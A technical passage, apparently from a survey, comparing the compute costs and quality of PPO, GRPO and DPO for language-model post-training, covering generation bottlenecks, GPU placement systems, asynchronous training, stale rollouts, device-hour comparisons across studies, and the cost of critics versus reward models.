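If the generation nodes were busy throughout, generation used about ten times as much active GPU time as training. (The report gives a ratio of five, but its node counts imply ten by the same calculation that produces its figure of 14 for the 7B model.) By the FLOP count, generation needs only a quarter as many operations as training, so each generation operation took very roughly 40 times as much GPU time as a training operation. Part of that gap comes from rollouts that the team discarded because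 every response in the group got the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

### Work and depth

Besta and colleagues compare PPO, GRPO and DPO using two measures from parallel computing, work and depth. Work is the total number of operations. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another, which sets a minimum running time no matter how many GPUs a developer has.

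| Method | Work in one training step | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Generation, then scoring by three models, then updates to the policy and critic | One forward pass per generated token, plus a few passes for scoring and updates |
| GRPO with a reward model | The same without the critic | The same chain of generated tokens, plus a few passes |
| DPO | Forward passes through the policy and reference model, then a policy update | A few passes, regardless of response length |

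For a 1,000-token response, PPO and GRPO need about 1,000 forward passes in sequence, while DPO needs two or three passes. Removing the critic or replacing the reward model with an automatic check reduces the computation, but not the number of sequential passes. DPO doesn't need this long sequence, so its running time is similar to that of supervised fine-tuning.

The depth result applies to each rollout. Many rollouts can run in parallel, and other models can score finished ones while the rest continue, so the result does not prove that generation must take most of the time. It does limit how much extra hardware can help. When Mei and colleagues added GPUs to runs of a fixed size, throughput with a 7B policy rose less than proportionally because sequential generation became the bottleneck. With a 34B policy, throughput initially rose more than proportionally because the extra memory let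 them divide the model in ways that needed less communication.

Most of the system improvements developed since 2023 leave the work unchanged and shorten the waiting. Let $G$ be the time for generation, $A$ the times for the three scoring models and $U$ the times for the two updates. If everything runs in sequence, a PPO step takes

$$G + A_{\mathrm{ref}} + A_{\mathrm{reward}} + A_{\mathrm{critic}} + U_{\mathrm{policy}} + U_{\mathrm{critic}}$$

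With the models on separate GPUs, the scoring models can run together and so can the updates, which gives

$$G + \max(A_{\mathrm{ref}}, A_{\mathrm{reward}}, A_{\mathrm{critic}}) + \max(U_{\mathrm{policy}}, U_{\mathrm{critic}})$$

Placing the models on separate GPUs leaves fewer GPUs for each model, so each one usually takes longer to run. Separate placement helps only if overlapping their work saves more time than this adds.

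### Faster generation software

Ordinary training software is poorly suited to generation, so most systems now use a separate inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. These engines manage the KV cache and batch requests efficiently. The trainer sends them the new weights after each policy update.

Small software changes can have large effects because each generation step does little arithmetic. Mei and colleagues tested CUDA graphs, which let a GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations without waiting for the CPU to launch each one. In the 7B test, this cut generation from 104.6 to 44.2 seconds, and its share of the whole step's time from 57% to 36%.

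Continuous batching keeps generation slots in use when response lengths vary. In a static batch, a slot whose response has finished stays empty until every other response is done. With continuous batching, the system immediately starts a new rollout in each free slot, so the load stays constant (*INTELLECT-3*, 2025). *Olmo 3* calculates the fraction of generation capacity that static batching would waste as the maximum response length minus the average, divided by the maximum. With a maximum of 32,000 tokens and an average of 14,628, this comes to as much as 54%. The Olmo 3 team's first version of continuous batching was slower than static batching until they added a separate thread to keep the queue full.

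Stopping unpromising rollouts early can also save time. *ARC* (2026) uses the partial responses to each prompt to determine whether the group is worth finishing, and it can resume groups stopped by mistake. This cut rollout time by 37.4% and preserved accuracy within statistical noise. If generation takes 80% of a run, the whole run would be about 30% shorter.

### Placing the models on GPUs

Standard distributed training methods assume a single model, as *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* (2023) pointed out. PPO has four, with different sizes and tasks. Developers have tried several ways of arranging them:

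- **DeepSpeed-Chat** spreads every model over all the GPUs and runs the steps in sequence. It temporarily rearranges the policy's weights for generation. No model needs its own machines, but dividing a model so widely adds communication.
- **OpenRLHF** uses three groups of GPUs: one for the policy and reference model, one for the critic and reward model, and one for the vLLM generation engine. The policy and critic can train at the same time, but the generation GPUs sit idle during the updates.
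- **HybridFlow**, which developers know as veRL, supports both shared and separate GPUs, so its users can choose an arrangement for each job.
- **ReaL**, the system from Mei and colleagues, can move a model's weights between steps. It searches for a good arrangement for each of the six tasks in a PPO step, using short timing tests to predict how long each would take.

In the 7B test, ReaL cut the step from 122.6 to 64.0 seconds on the same 16 GPUs. The largest saving came from generation, which fell from 44.2 to 16.3 seconds when ReaL split each copy of the model across fewer GPUs and ran more copies. ReaL also trained the policy and critic at the same time, on eight GPUs each. The two updates took 26.6 and 28.1 seconds, so this stage took about 28 seconds instead of 49. Using half as many GPUs barely slowed each update, because the original arrangement had spent so much time on communication.

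The gain was smaller when the models differed in size. With a 70B policy and a 7B critic on 128 GPUs, the step time fell from 546.8 to 383.1 seconds, a speed-up of 1.4 times. ReaL ran the policy and critic updates in sequence because the small critic would have finished long before the policy.

In the best case, ReaL was 3.58 times as fast as early versions of four open-source systems (DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF, NeMo-Aligner and veRL). Its average gain over the uniform arrangement is more informative. That gain was 54% across the main tests and 81% with a context length of 8,192 tokens.

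ReaL also sped up other methods, raising average throughput by 87% over the uniform arrangement in tests with DPO, GRPO and ReMax. ReMax gained most because its two generation calls could run together. GRPO gained less because its groups of eight responses per prompt had already made generation more efficient. GRPO's extra rollouts therefore add less time than one would expect from their FLOPs, at least while the GPUs have spare arithmetic capacity.

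RLHFuse overlaps steps at a finer level, so the reward model, reference model and critic can process each finished response while the policy is still writing the others. It also interleaves small batches from the policy and critic updates, so that each update fills gaps in the other's schedule. Besta and colleagues cite a throughput gain of up to 3.7 times but don't name the baseline. In the 7B test from Mei and colleagues, all the scoring took 21.7 of 122.6 seconds, so overlapping it completely with generation would have given a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Larger gains require very uneven response lengths or a less efficient baseline.

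### Generating and training at the same time

In a synchronous system, the policy finishes a batch of rollouts, and the next batch starts only after training has updated the weights. An asynchronous system keeps generating during training, using slightly older weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues studied this approach for language models in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024). *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their approach as learning from newly generated but off-policy data, meaning responses from a different version of the policy than the one being trained.

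If generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs, a step takes as long as the slower of the two instead of their sum. This overlap alone would have saved little time for Olmo 3. A step with 1,000 seconds of generation and 125 seconds of training would fall from 1,125 to 1,000 seconds, or by 11%. Asynchronous systems save much more time by not making every GPU wait for the slowest rollout.

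Updating the weights in the middle of a response removes another delay. A synchronous system waits for all current rollouts to finish before it loads new weights. With in-flight updates, the inference engine loads them with little or no pause and continues the unfinished responses. *Olmo 3* reports up to four times the throughput on the same hardware, with no loss of accuracy. With this and other improvements, a repeat of the 7B reasoning run took six days instead of about 15 and reached similar performance.

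*MOLT* (2026) compares asynchronous and synchronous training of a 1.5B model on 16 GPUs. 12,000 updates took 68.55 hours asynchronously and 164.77 hours synchronously, a 2.4-fold speed-up. Overlapping two stages can at most double the speed, so some of the gain must have come from not waiting for slow rollouts. After 6,000 updates, average accuracy on five math benchmarks was almost the same, at 48.80% for asynchronous training and 48.91% for synchronous. These results are for a small model on tasks with checkable answers and may not carry over to preference tuning with a learned reward model.

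Large developers now run this design on thousands of GPUs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an asynchronous system that processed more than 80 million rollouts across twelve production jobs. The system was configured with up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, or about 4.5 inference GPUs per training GPU.

A fixed split between the two groups can leave GPUs idle when the workload changes. *ReFlow* notes that the resources each stage needs shift during training and vary with the model, task and hardware. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) avoids a fixed split by having generation and training take turns on the same GPUs. Once enough rollouts are ready, training interrupts the unfinished ones, which continue later under newer weights, so the system doesn't wait for slow rollouts. DeepSeek uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning. Miles, by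 contrast, starts a fully asynchronous run only if generation and training have separate GPUs.

The separate groups also need more memory, because the inference GPUs must hold their own copy of the policy's weights (16 GB for an 8B model). These GPUs don't need the gradients or optimizer state, so the total is well below double.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) says that most large-scale implementations still train synchronously, collecting a full batch of rollouts before training on it. In *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), training can start on finished rollouts while others are still in progress, but every rollout in the batch comes from the same current policy.

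### The risk of stale rollouts

A rollout becomes stale when the policy changes after generating it. Its rewards may then be a poor guide to improving the current policy, because an earlier version wrote the text. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) points out that the longest rollouts slow generation and are also the most out of date when they finish.

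The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each piece of training data by how likely it is under the current policy relative to the policy that generated it. The weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so it can become extreme. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than before, the weight is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO normally apply the ratio to individual tokens and clip it, which avoids multiplying the ratios together but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

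Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a few stale rollouts can dominate an update in highly asynchronous runs, making it much noisier. A fall in the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted rollouts that would carry the same information, reliably predicted this problem. For example, a batch of 64 has an effective size close to one if a single rollout has nearly all the weight. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline designed to reduce noise. It kept training stable even when the rollouts were 128 updates old.

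GRPO is awkward to run asynchronously because it needs the rewards of a whole group to calculate each advantage. One slow response delays the rest of its group, and the waiting responses become more outdated relative to the current policy. PPO can use each rollout as soon as it finishes because its baseline comes from the critic. The critic takes extra compute and memory, but it may make scheduling more flexible.

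Clipping, PPO's limit on each update, causes a different problem when an old version of the policy generated the data. It can hold the policy near that outdated and worse version. Besta and colleagues explain that AReaL, an asynchronous training system, avoids this by using two versions of the policy. It corrects the weights using the version that generated each rollout, but applies the limit around a different, more suitable version.

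Many developers limit how old the data can be. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that discards rollouts more than one optimizer step old and makes the trainer wait if no suitable batch is ready. This gives up some speed for fresher data. Instella-MoE's instruction-following training also allows a one-step lag, but a later stage is synchronous because a teacher model has to score the current student's responses.

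With in-flight updates, different parts of the same response come from different versions of the policy. The Olmo 3 and Motif 3 systems also keep the KV cache computed with the old weights, so the policy generates new tokens using cached values that its current weights would not have produced. Recomputing the cache would remove this mismatch but take extra time.

Older data does not always make results worse. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition math and code generation, and learned more from each rollout because it could reuse earlier ones. How old the data can safely be therefore depends partly on the learning method.

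## What have side-by-side runs found about time and quality?

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 ran PPO and DPO in the same codebase and reported how long each took. PPO used about 1.3 to 14 times as many device-hours as DPO, and perhaps 18 times as many in one case. A PPO rollout needs only about 1.4 times as many FLOPs as a DPO pair. PPO produced slightly better models in one study and about equally good ones in the other two.

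Newer studies mostly compare online methods, which train on responses newly generated by the policy, with offline methods, which train on a fixed dataset. They find larger differences in quality on some tasks. The best-controlled study suggests that training on new responses matters more than the choice between a DPO loss and a reinforcement learning loss.

### Device-hours in the early comparisons

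In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B with PPO and DPO on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Both methods started from the same supervised model and the same 10,000 instructions with preference labels, which PPO used to train its reward model. PPO also had 20,000 unlabeled prompts to respond to. Its results peaked after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on the whole machine, or under 16 GPU-hours. One pass of DPO took less than three hours on half the machine, or under 12 GPU-hours.

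Compute use was nearly equal only because PPO could stop early. If 80 steps took two hours, the full schedule of 390 steps would have taken almost ten hours, or 78 GPU-hours, more than six times the limit for DPO. Stopping early also gave better models. After quality peaked, the policy's reward-model scores kept rising while evaluators liked its responses less. But developers don't know in advance when quality will peak, so they have to train past that point or evaluate checkpoints along the way.

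PPO's two hours also exclude reward model training. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took less than an hour on this machine. A reward model processes two responses per pair, so training one might have taken up to two hours, which would double PPO's total.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned Tulu 2, a 13B model, on Google's TPUv3 chips. Their best dataset was UltraFeedback, about 61,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4. PPO took three days on a pod (a cluster of linked TPUs) of size 256, and the reward model took roughly ten hours to train. DPO took nine hours. The team used pods of size 128 and 256 and doesn't say which one ran DPO, so PPO used either 8 or 16 times as much chip time. Including the reward model's training raises the ratio to between roughly 8.6 and 18.

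Later in 2024, the Tulu 3 team at the Allen Institute for AI compared the methods again, apparently on its 8B model. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes and DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many node-hours.

The table gives these times in device-hours. The conversion assumes that each Tulu 3 node had eight H100s, as in the team's other runs, and that the TPU pod sizes count cores, as Google's names usually do, with two cores per chip.

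| Study | Policy | PPO | DPO | Ratio | Reward model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 7B | Under 16 A100-hours | Under 12 A100-hours | About 1.3 at the limits | Not counted |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13B | 9,216 TPU chip-hours | 576 or 1,152 TPU chip-hours | 8 or 16 | Another 640 or 1,280 chip-hours |
| Tulu 3 team | 8B | 448 H100-hours | 32 H100-hours | 14 | Apparently not counted |

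### Why the ratio varies so much

The amount of arithmetic explains little of the difference in chip-hours. In the 13B comparison, PPO took at least eight times as many chip-hours as DPO, even though its estimated FLOP count is lower if the responses were equally long. DPO made three passes over its pairs, which by the FLOP count takes at least $40P$ per token position. PPO made one pass over the same number of prompts, with one response to each and one update per response, which takes $22P$. Reward model training adds about $12P$, bringing the PPO total to about $34P$.

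Ivison and colleagues report that generation took up more than 95% of PPO training time. Their policy generated only 64 responses per step, each at most 1,024 tokens long, so one pass over the prompts took about 950 steps. That pass lasted three days, or about four and a half minutes per step. In Mei and colleagues' 7B test, 16 H100s finished a whole PPO step with 512 responses in about two minutes, even before any improvement to model placement.

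Ivison and colleagues tested this explanation by generating 512 responses at a time. Training time fell from 60 hours with the standard setup to 12. (Elsewhere they give three days for the standard setup.) If the pods were the same size, the faster version took only a third longer than DPO, not counting the reward model. Most of the factor of 8 or 16 therefore came from the size of the generation batch, which a developer can change.

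In *AlpacaFarm*, PPO needed four to nine times as much arithmetic as DPO by the FLOP count, but took about the same number of GPU-hours. PPO generated about 20,000 to 41,000 responses in 40 to 80 steps and trained on each of them twice, while DPO went through its 10,000 pairs once. Conditions for generation were good, with 512 responses per step and models trained to write fewer than 300 tokens, but generation should still not be faster than training per operation. The DPO code was probably slow, or the DPO run finished well inside the three-hour limit.

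By a rough estimate, the factor of 14 for Tulu 3 comes almost equally from PPO needing more FLOPs and using the hardware less efficiently. PPO used 300,000 rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens. The final 8B DPO run processed about 271,000 pairs in ten hours on one node, so four hours is enough for roughly 109,000. PPO would then have needed 3.8 times as many FLOPs as DPO. The remaining factor of 3.7 has to come from less efficient use of the hardware, most likely because generation is slow.

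Counting reward model training changes the ratio most when the PPO run is short. This step could double the training time in *AlpacaFarm*, but it adds only 7% to 14% in the 13B comparison. A developer who runs PPO several times with the same reward model needs to train it only once.

None of these ratios is a good forecast for a run in 2026. The three studies predate most of the asynchronous training systems now in use, which would lower the ratio, while longer responses in reasoning tasks would raise it.

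### What the extra hours bought

PPO and DPO tied in *AlpacaFarm*, where AI judges preferred each model's responses to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 46.8% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the supervised model that both started from. The judges were OpenAI models run with a mix of 13 prompts. They agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, about as often as a single human rater did (66%).

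Dubois and colleagues still rank PPO first, partly because human raters chose responses from a PPO model trained on human feedback over Davinci003's 55.1% of the time. They did not run the same test for DPO, so the result doesn't show which of the two methods is better. Length may also have helped PPO. After 40 steps, its responses averaged 683 characters, compared with 278 for the supervised model, and the human raters chose the longer response 62% of the time.

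Ivison and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of the three. They trained both methods on five datasets and averaged the scores from 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
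| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Differences in some skills were larger. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. On these numbers, PPO might be worth the time for a coding assistant, but DPO would be the better choice for a developer who cares most about truthful answers.

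A 70B reward model raised the UltraFeedback result to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, while other scores hardly changed. Training and scoring with the larger reward model also take more compute and memory, so the 1.8-point lead over DPO comes from an even less equal comparison than the 1.2-point lead.

The closest comparison at equal training time uses the faster version of PPO. With 512 responses per batch, it scored 61.1 after 12 hours of training, while DPO scored 61.0 after nine. When it generated four responses to each prompt, in somewhat smaller batches, it scored 61.4 after 32 hours. The slow version of PPO scored 61.7 in this test, half a point below the 62.2 in the main results for the same setup. If those scores came from separate runs, chance differences between runs are nearly as large as PPO's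 average lead.

Ivison and colleagues conclude that PPO loses a little quality unless the current policy generates every response. With larger batches, some responses come from a slightly older version of the policy.

The team also tried both methods on Llama 3 8B, with similar results: 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO and 65.8 for PPO with a 70B reward model. But adding more math and coding prompts to the setup with the 70B reward model lowered its score to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3. PPO has more components that can fail than DPO, and here it failed after a change that had done little harm on the 13B model.

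In the Tulu 3 comparison, PPO matched DPO or scored slightly below it. The team tried several KL penalties and warm-up settings for PPO, but trained its reward model only once and did not try to improve it. They thought more compute or tuning might well have raised PPO's scores.

An earlier Tulu 3 experiment shows how much tuning can matter. The supervised model scored 55.7, standard DPO 55.2, and two PPO runs 54.5 and 55.5. The team then tried six settings of length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, and scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. That 10.5-point range is far larger than the differences between the methods' best scores. Length-normalized DPO had the highest score, but it also had the most attempts.

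### The case for training on new responses

PPO's supporters have a theoretical reason to expect it to do better than DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. For example, if training moves the preferred response's log-ratio from 0 to −1 and the rejected one's from 0 to −5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 with $\beta = 0.1$. But the policy now gives the preferred response only 37% of its original probability. The lost probability has gone to other responses that nobody has compared, which may be good or bad.

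An online method would sample and score some of those responses, and if they were bad, the next update would make them less likely. Offline DPO doesn't sample responses from the model during training, so it gets no feedback on them.

This problem should be worst when the pairs look unlike anything the policy would write. Ivison and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which DPO did poorly on such data, while PPO and a partly online form of DPO did better, including on tests of safety and code. They also cite Tajwar and colleagues, who found that sampling from the current policy matters most when the best responses are far from what the starting model usually produces.

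Online training can also reinforce behaviors that are rare in the preference data. Ivison and colleagues found that their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to work through math problems step by step, even without examples in the prompt. They suspect this difference explains much of PPO's lead in reasoning.

Another advantage of PPO is that it can learn from unlabeled prompts. When Ivison and colleagues used the GSM8K training questions as prompts, with a 70B reward model, test accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. DPO would first have needed labeled pairs of answers to those questions.

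PPO may also benefit if judging a response is easier to learn than writing a good one. The reward model could then learn more from the same pairs than the policy could directly, and training against it could improve the policy. The evidence for this is mixed. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13B reward model on about four times as much data, its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained against it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 with the original reward model.

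### Is it the algorithm or the data?

PPO and offline DPO differ in both their loss and their data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two factors by running the DPO loss on responses from progressively more recent versions of the model. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, in most runs, used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight for generation.

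For offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. For online DPO, the current policy wrote new ones at every step. For semi-online DPO, the generation GPUs received new weights only after every 5, 10 or 100 training steps. The team also ran GRPO fully online. An automatic check identified correct answers to math problems. For general instructions, an 8B reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

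The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition-style problems, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test in which an AI judge compares responses. The math and instruction results come from separately trained models.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
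| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in math and by 22 to 30 points in instruction following, with the same loss function. The offline pairs came from the starting model itself, so training on another model's writing can't explain the gap. GRPO did no better than online DPO, so in this experiment the whole advantage of online training came from fresh responses, and reinforcement learning added nothing.

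Training can also work well with responses generated by older weights. In math, semi-online DPO scored 58.9%, as good as any other method tested, although the model generating the responses received new weights only every 100 steps. A long interval between updates lets the system generate the responses for many training steps at once.

The instruction-following gap may overstate the difference people would notice. The reward model selected both the training pairs and the checkpoint to test, and AI judges determined the win rates. A model that has learned to produce what AI judges rate highly would do well at every stage. Changing only the judge reduces the gap between online and offline DPO from 30 points to 22. The gap is much smaller in the math results, which don't have this problem.

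These results support online training more strongly than they support PPO. Online DPO has no critic, but it loses most of offline DPO's speed advantage because it generates responses during training. The scores also compare each method's best checkpoint rather than checkpoints trained for equal GPU-hours.

### How far can better pairs close the gap?

The 13B results support the argument that offline DPO's data matters more than its loss. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO models on 14 datasets, and the models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets in the comparison by at least 2.3 points. Switching to a better public dataset of the same size also adds no training time, whereas PPO multiplied it by at least eight.

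*AlpacaFarm* used 10,000 instructions, which is few by later standards, but larger datasets do not always give better results. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a mixture of public DPO data, curated by response quality and reward scores, outperformed larger individual datasets. *Tulu 3* reports that adding new prompts improved DPO, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. On average, 383,000 pairs from UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts did about as well as one pair per prompt.

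Training for longer on the same pairs doesn't seem to help much either. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests DPO on a 3B Llama model with two passes over UltraFeedback instead of one. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred response in unseen pairs fell from 71.2% to 68.4%, and its RewardBench score fell from 75.5 to 73.3. Three related losses with added margins also scored lower on both measures after the second pass, although two of them improved in win rate. In a compute-matched comparison, giving offline DPO as many GPU-hours as PPO is therefore of little use if the hours go into more passes over the same data.

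Changing the loss is no more promising. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained 1.5B-parameter models with 20 versions of DPO, five times each, and tested them on GSM8K. After correction for the number of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than the original, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

The most direct remaining way to improve DPO is to use fresher preference pairs. Tulu 3 found that DPO gave better results when some of the responses in the pairs came from the model about to be tuned. This provides part of the benefit of online training without generating responses during the training run, though someone still has to generate and label them beforehand.

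### Comparisons with equal compute or tuning

Fixing a target quality and measuring how long each method takes to reach it can make the comparison fairer. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, does this on eight A100s. To reach a 65% win rate on dialogue prompts, DPO needed 48 GPU-hours and PPO needed 67, including rollouts. That ratio of 1.4 is close to the low end of the earlier studies. PPO needed slightly less preference data, 3.3 billion tokens compared with 3.6 billion for DPO.

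These figures deserve caution. The paper lists emissions of 20 kg of CO₂ for the DPO run and 28 kg for PPO, but its assumptions about power and carbon intensity imply about 10 kg and 14 kg. It also reports about 15% overhead for its new method relative to DPO, but lists fewer GPU-hours for that method (42) than for DPO. In its human evaluation, PPO's final win rate on dialogue was 67.9% and DPO's was 64.7%. With 200 test items, that 3.2-point gap is about the size of the sampling error in either score.

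Li compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same software, starting models, data and learning rate for each. At 1.5B parameters, the best version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO. But on MATH, a harder set of problems, these three methods and two others finished within 0.54 points of one another. At 0.5B, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on GSM8K, 34.0% to 32.5%.

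Online training was also less reliable in Li's tests. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B, although those results came from checkpoints after the first pass. Li didn't run online methods at 3B or 7B, so the study doesn't show whether GRPO's lead holds in larger models. The ranking of the offline methods did change completely with size, with SimPO going from the worst at 1.5B to the best at 7B, where it scored 85.8%.

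Li used the same settings across methods but did not equalize compute or tuning. Each online run used two GPUs and each offline run used one. All methods shared a learning rate, and SimPO ran with $\beta = 0.1$, whereas the Tulu 3 team had tried values of 2 and 10. Identical settings can disadvantage a method that works best with different ones, so SimPO's poor results in small models may partly reflect the settings.

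Tuning can take much more compute than any single run. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), experiments with an 8B Qwen3 model used 1,578 H100-hours for training and another 500 for evaluation. The training hours alone equal about 49 DPO runs like the one in the Tulu 3 comparison, or three and a half of its PPO runs. An ordinary developer would try far fewer settings than this hyperparameter study did. Still, it shows that producing a well-tuned DPO model can take more compute than producing an untuned PPO model, a possibility that comparisons of single runs leave out.

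If both methods need the same number of tuning runs, more runs widen the difference in GPU-hours but leave the ratio unchanged. Ten runs of each at Tulu 3's rates would take 4,480 GPU-hours for PPO and 320 for DPO. With the GPU-hours of one PPO run, the Tulu 3 team could have trained 14 DPO models with different settings or datasets and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested DPO this way against PPO with a learned reward model.

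## How much of the cost is the critic, and how much is the reward model?

When all the models are the same size, the critic takes roughly a quarter to a third of the time in a PPO step, while a frozen reward model takes about 6%. The reward model requires more resources if developers have to train it first, keep updating it, or replace it with one that generates written judgments. Experiments can measure what the critic and the reward model each use by timing each step separately or changing one component.

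### How critic-free methods replace the critic

Where PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward, critic-free methods subtract a baseline taken from other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a reward model scores four responses to a prompt 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. ReMax's baseline is the score of the greedy response, which is generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, say 0.6. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average of the other three scores, so the best response gets 0.9 − (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.53. GRPO uses the average of all four scores, 0.5, and their standard deviation, 0.255.

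| Score | ReMax advantage | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.30 | +0.53 | +1.57 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −1.18 |

RLOO and GRPO differ less than they appear to in the table. Without the division, GRPO's advantages would be exactly three-quarters of RLOO's, and optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor.

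Dividing by the standard deviation can cause trouble with a learned reward model. Four responses that score 0.509, 0.505, 0.504 and 0.502 get the same GRPO advantages as the four in the table, although their scores are nearly equal. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) notes that pass/fail rewards limit this problem. If a group of up to 16 responses includes both passes and failures, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. Continuous rewards have no such minimum, so uninformative groups can get as much weight as informative ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

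All three methods need additional responses. ReMax generates and scores a greedy response used only as a baseline. RLOO and GRPO train on every response, but they need at least two per prompt and often use eight or more. By the FLOP count, two critic-free rollouts take more computation than one PPO rollout ($28P$ compared with $22P$ per token). Dropping the critic therefore reduces computation only if the total number of rollouts is less than about 1.6 times the number PPO uses.

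Some of those rollouts are wasted, because a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal. A policy that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get all eight responses right 43% of the time. Exact ties are much rarer with a reward model's continuous scores.

Critic-free methods also assign credit less precisely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if the reasoning is sound for 900 tokens and then goes wrong, all the tokens are penalized. A good critic might predict a reward of 0.8 before the mistake and 0.3 after it. PPO can use that drop to mainly penalize the tokens where the reasoning went wrong.

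### What removing the critic saves

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), who introduced ReMax, found that it used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO with a 7B model, which is close to the critic's 44% share of PPO's memory in the earlier count. The Hugging Face article *Putting RL Back in RLHF* (2024) reports that RLOO uses 50% to 70% less memory than PPO and trains two to three times as fast. By the FLOP count, removing the critic would make training only about 1.6 times as fast, so other differences between the two programs probably contributed.

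The timings in *Unlocking the Critic* can be used to separate the time spent on the critic from everything else. The paper trained 4B policies on math problems with verifiable rewards, using 1,024 rollouts per step. One run updated the critic at every step, and another kept it frozen. The table gives median times.

| Part of the step | Trained critic | Frozen critic |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 181 s | 176 s |
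| Old policy's probabilities | 43 s | 42 s |
| Critic predictions | 38 s | 37 s |
| Policy update | 160 s | 156 s |
| Critic update | 151 s | None |
| **Whole step** | **582 s** | **421 s** |

A trained critic's predictions and updates take 189 seconds, or 32% of the step. In the 7B test by Mei and colleagues, the critic took 25%. Both are below the critic's 36% share of FLOPs, mainly because generation is slow.

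The run had no reward model, but the critic's prediction time gives a rough estimate of how long one would take. A reward model of the same size would process the same responses in one forward pass, which takes about 38 seconds. That would be 6% of the longer step, the same share that Mei and colleagues measured for an actual reward model. In these two tests, the critic takes four to five times as long as a reward model of the same size.

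Removing the critic altogether would cut the step to about 393 seconds. GRPO could save this time without generating more rollouts, because the PPO run already generated eight responses per prompt. If PPO had used one response per prompt, GRPO would have had to generate several times as many rollouts or train on fewer prompts.

### Using the critic as the reward

The run with the frozen critic uses a method called reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), in which the critic also supplies the reward. This is possible because of what a critic learns when the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its prediction at any point should approach the probability that the response will turn out to be correct:

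$$V_\phi(x,y_{\le t}) \approx \Pr(\text{correct} \mid x,y_{\le t})$$

That prediction at the last token can replace the result of the automatic check. PPO already computes the prediction, so RFPO needs no other reward model or additional forward pass.

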